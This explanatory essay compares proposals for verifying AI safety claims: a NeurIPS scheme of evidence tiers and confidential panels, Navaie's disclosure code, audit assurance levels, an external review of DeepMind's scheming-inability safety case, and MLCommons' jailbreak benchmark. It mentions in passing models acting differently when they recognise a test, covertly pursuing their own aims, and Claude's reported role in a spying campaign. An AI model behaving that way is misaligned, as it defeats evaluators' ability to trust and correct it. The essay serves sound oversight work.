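The model must also be advanced. It qualifies if its training took more calculations than the thresholds in EU or Californian law. The rules also cover a paper about a smaller model if it reports any test of certain dangerous abilities, such as hacking without human help. This applies even if the test found no such abilities, because otherwise authors could avoid the rules by reporting that the model lacks them.

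Authors would have to list every such claim in the paper. For each one, they would state what it covers, which artefacts a checker would need, how openly they are willing to share those artefacts and why, and what remains uncertain.

Authors would also write a scope statement saying which version of the model they tested, whether the test was offline or in live use, and which other components were running, such as monitoring or human review. The statement would have to disclose known weaknesses, for example that the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. This caution is needed because, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. If the scope statement were missing or vague, reviewers would treat the claim as limited, however much evidence had been released. They would also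 flag any safety figure without a confidence interval or another measure of uncertainty.

### Three tiers of evidence

Authors would normally publish everything needed to rerun the test, including the prompts, code, scoring rules and exact model version. Their claim could then be as strong as the results allow.

If publishing the artefacts behind a safety claim would create a material risk, a confidential panel would examine them instead. Readers would get a summary of the methods and results, the reasons for each redaction and a statement of what the panel had examined. The paper could still make a strong claim, but with qualifications.

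Some evidence may be too dangerous to share even with the panel. Authors would then have to explain why neither publication nor confidential review was possible, and weaken the claim to what the evidence can support. They could mention the result as background, but could not use it to argue that a model falls below a danger threshold or is fit for release. A paper that depended mainly on such a result would not be suitable for NeurIPS as an empirical safety paper.

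This last rule is the most original part of the proposal because it penalizes secrecy. If the filter company refused to show its prompts to anyone, it could write that internal tests had found few failures, but not that the filter made the chatbot safe to release. At present it can make the stronger claim even if it withholds the prompts.

Authors would be tempted to ask for more secrecy than they need, so reviewers would check the choice of tier. The panel could also decide that artefacts submitted as sensitive were harmless and should be published.

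### An invented paper with three claims

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the rules with an invented paper about a model called Frontier-7B. If the name means that the model has seven billion parameters, it is probably too small to meet the training threshold, but the rules still apply because the invented paper reports a test of weapons-related help.

The first claim, which goes to the confidential panel, is that the model stays below a set danger threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons on a secret set of 2,400 prompts. The second, which anyone can check, is that safety training raised the refusal rate on a public set of prompts from 71% to 94%, a gain of 23 percentage points (95% confidence interval 19.4 to 26.7). The third is that 90 days of monitoring after release suggested no increase in incidents. Outsiders cannot examine the monitoring, so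 the paper may include it only as context.

For the first claim, the panel receives access to the tested model, the prompts, the instructions given to the AI model that judged the answers, the score for every prompt and the reasoning behind the threshold. It finds the claim adequately supported within its stated scope, with three caveats. First, the AI judge disagreed with the majority of human judges on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample. At that rate it would have scored about 190 of the 2,400 answers differently from people, and the comparison with the threshold did not allow for this. Second, the test gave the model only single prompts and no software for working through a task in steps. Third, nobody checked whether the model behaved differently because it recognised the test.

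The invented panel missed another problem. The paper's title credits refusal training with bringing the danger below the threshold, but according to the scope statement, the testers had relaxed the model's refusals and switched off its other safeguards. A low score under those conditions suggests that the model knows too little to be dangerous, but is weak evidence of whether the training works. Readers can notice this only because the authors had to describe the version they tested, so the example supports requiring scope statements and is also a warning that panels can miss such errors.

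### The panel and the five-paper limit

The panel would have five to seven members serving three-year terms. They would be academics without recent funding from a leading AI company, staff of government institutes such as UK AISI, and researchers from evaluators such as METR, if no single developer supplies most of the evaluator's money. Company researchers could advise but not vote. Members would step aside from a review if they had written a paper with the authors in the past five years.

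Reviewers would sign non-disclosure agreements and read the artefacts in a secure environment run by a host organisation, which would log access and forbid copies. Each review would produce a public statement of 200 to 500 words, printed with the paper.

The conference would assign each paper to a host by subject, so that authors couldn't choose a lenient one. Having several hosts would also protect the system if a government withdrew its institute. This was a sensible precaution, since the proposal names the US institute, now called CAISI, as a possible host, and a month later White House officials told it to stop publishing its assessments.

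NeurIPS reviewers don't normally know who wrote a paper. The host would have to know, but it would pass the artefacts to the panel without names. Panel members could often guess the company anyway, because so few companies train the largest models.

In the scheme's first year, authors would only fill in the inventory and scope statement, which ordinary reviewers would check. The panel would begin in the second year and review at most five papers per year. Reviewing each paper would take an estimated 40 to 60 hours, or roughly six to twelve hours per panel member. Five papers is very few for a conference that accepts thousands, and the proposal describes this limit as a starting point. It also suggests that a single expert could review less hazardous artefacts, such as a commercially valuable set of harmless prompts.

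In the third year, accepted papers would carry one of three labels: "Publicly Reproducible", "Confidentially Reviewed" or "Restricted Claim". Authors who broke the rules would face penalties ranging from a request for revision to rejection. The Oxford group hopes other conferences will follow, as ICML, ICLR and ACL did after NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019.

### Leaks, capture and companies that stay away

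Showing dangerous material to more people makes a leak more likely. The Oxford group replies that medical ethics boards and classified research panels already handle sensitive files, and that the hosts would be institutions with such procedures. This is reasonable, but an access log mostly helps to trace a leak afterwards.

Capture is a harder problem because few people are qualified to judge these claims, and many have worked with the companies. Strict conflict-of-interest rules address this but shrink the pool of reviewers further. The proposal improves on the companies' own arrangements in one respect, because the conference would pick the reviewers.

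The most serious objection is that companies would publish elsewhere. The Oxford group answers that companies submit important work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a standing that a corporate report lacks. If a company can't accept even confidential review, they add, "that is information about the claim". But Anthropic published its claims about the nuclear classifier, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in its own documents, where a NeurIPS rule would not have applied, and governments and customers still paid attention. Such a rule would mainly affect academics and company researchers who want a conference paper, unless regulators or customers began to ask for the labels.

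### Who decides what to withhold

The Oxford rules say little about how a company should decide that something is too dangerous to publish before it submits a paper. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, published in July, fills that gap. Navaie, who works at Lancaster University, proposes a code of eight principles for safety research, including a four-level ladder for disclosure:

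- full publication
- publication with dangerous or commercially sensitive passages redacted
- access for vetted outsiders, much as IBBIS gives access to the Paraphrase Project's data
- delayed release, in which the authors announce at once what they are withholding and why, and publish it when the risk has fallen

Before withholding anything, researchers would convene a committee of at least three people: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no part in the study, and an outside expert. The committee would record who could misuse the material and in what way, how much harm was plausible, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, which level of the ladder applied, and when to reconsider. A public log would list the categories of withheld material and the members who signed. Anyone could appeal, and a committee with at least half new members would hear the case.

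For the filter company, the log might record that the committee withheld ten successful attacks until engineers repaired the filter. If the company also wanted to hide its poor German results, it would have to list results by language as a withheld category, and named people would have to defend the decision. Outsiders could then challenge that specific decision. Panel members in the Oxford scheme, by contrast, would sign only by role.

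The committee's obvious weakness is that the lead researcher helps judge whether to withhold her own evidence. A company could also replace the outside expert with its internal safety team when the subject is proprietary, although claims about reducing severe risks would still need a named external reviewer. Navaie wants a formal board, with standing members and minutes, for claims that justify releasing a model.

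Checking would also increase with the stakes. Someone exploring an early idea would only have to label guesses as guesses, disclose conflicts of interest and keep a list of uncertainties. Someone claiming that a method reduces catastrophic risk would need an independent team to repeat the work or try to break it. Navaie would choose some of these claims for outside verification by lottery, so that a company couldn't steer checkers towards its best results. But the code lets claims used to justify release depart from the full requirements under a "documented infohazard exception". The most important claims could therefore receive less checking than the code otherwise requires, and unlike the Oxford rules, the ladder would not automatically weaken those claims.

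Navaie coded ten published alignment papers to estimate how common independent checking is. None cited an outside replication, audit or red-team study of its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite one could be as high as 28%, and Navaie coded them alone. A larger study with two coders is under way.

### How far to trust an audit

When an outsider has approved a claim, readers also need to know how thoroughly the outsider checked it. The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 are meant to show this. At the first level, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about one system. At the second, auditors see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole organisation. The group recommends the first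 level for all developers of frontier models and the second, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced developers.

METR's May review of Anthropic's staff survey seems close to the first level, since METR worked from Anthropic's summaries of its conversations with staff. The METR staff now working inside Anthropic could get closer to the second. Publishing the level of each review would help readers see that the two deserve different amounts of trust.

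The same group wants audit findings to lapse when the conditions behind them change, for instance when a company updates its model. To keep auditors honest, they propose standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and audit firms. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke the accreditation of bad auditors, modelled on the board that oversees the accounting firms of US public companies.

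### What reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case lacked

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows what a review without confidential access involves. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In its published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing it. They had little contact with the company, except that it clarified the main claim at the start and had a chance to comment on their draft.

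Google DeepMind's safety case lacked much of the information the reviewers needed. It did not define "severe harm", so they wrote their own definition. They could not tell whether the safety case covered the model alone or also the tools and safeguards around it, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or a company with about 185,000 employees. They had no access to any hazard analysis behind the argument, and they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on the model's release or had written it only as research.

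The reviewers still found substantial problems, because the company had published its reasoning step by step. For one premise, the company labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal modelling or worked examples. A careful outsider can catch an unsupported premise in a published argument without signing a confidentiality agreement.

The reviewers recommend that developers tell them what decision a safety case supports, what system and environment it assumes, how long it stays valid and what would invalidate it. The Oxford scope statement would supply part of this. The reviewers' workload also suggests that the NeurIPS estimate may be too low. Six people working one day a week for three months spend about 600 hours, at least ten times what the Oxford group allows for a paper. Reviewing a whole safety case takes more work than reviewing one claim,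 but a panel member with ten hours may not have time to question the premises.

### Which failures the rules would have caught

None of these proposals applied to the cases in earlier sections. The table gives a judgement on whether each proposal would have exposed the problem if the people involved had followed it in full.

| Problem | Oxford rules for NeurIPS | Navaie's code | Second-level audit |
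|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic reported no false alarms from its nuclear classifier without saying how high the true rate could be | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| The lowest answer in Anthropic's staff survey covered every probability below 50% | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| The hypothetical filter company left out its poor German results | Only if the panel asked | Probably | Probably |
| Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for eleven months on contractors' chats | No | No | Probably |
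| Nobody could check that Claude did 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign | No | No | Possibly |
| An economics preprint reported a 44% rise in new materials | No | No | No |

A rule requiring authors to give the uncertainty of every number would have solved the first problem without confidential access. The code is strongest on omitted results because it would require researchers to register their plans in advance and report failures as well as successes. If the company had registered a German test, its absence from the report would be obvious. An auditor searching the company's records would have a better chance of finding an unregistered test.

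Audits work best for problems with how a company operates, because a paper about a filter can't show whether the filter is in use. An auditor with access to the logs might also have checked the spying figure, if Anthropic had first defined "work". None of the schemes covers the materials preprint, because it was not about AI safety. An ordinary requirement to show the journal or university proof that the data existed would have done more than these schemes.

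### What is already in use

Parts of these schemes are already in use. Journals have accepted the IBBIS arrangement. Anthropic's three access levels also tie what reviewers may see to what they may publish, although the levels sort evaluators rather than claims. Navaie calls the code a proposal that nobody has yet validated, and lists a trial with a conference, funder or laboratory as the last of four planned stages.

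The closest working example of a public test backed by confidential evidence is a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, that measures how well AI models resist jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026, reports overall results for eight open-weight models, the scoring rubric and the error rates of the automated judge. MLCommons withheld the attack prompts and code because publishing them could help attackers and let developers train their models for the test. It keeps the full record for authorised auditors and trusted researchers.

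Maple and colleagues treated each publication decision as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm from each piece of information. They withheld each model's results for individual types of danger partly because one member organisation had argued that such sensitive figures should appear only with margins of error, and the automated judge wasn't yet accurate enough to provide them. MLCommons expects to publish more of these figures once the judge is accurate enough, but for weapons of mass destruction it expects to publish only results pooled across all the models.

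This arrangement is close to the Oxford group's confidential tier but has no independent panel. MLCommons has reported only one confidential review so far, in which one of its member organisations examined how MLCommons had implemented the attacks.
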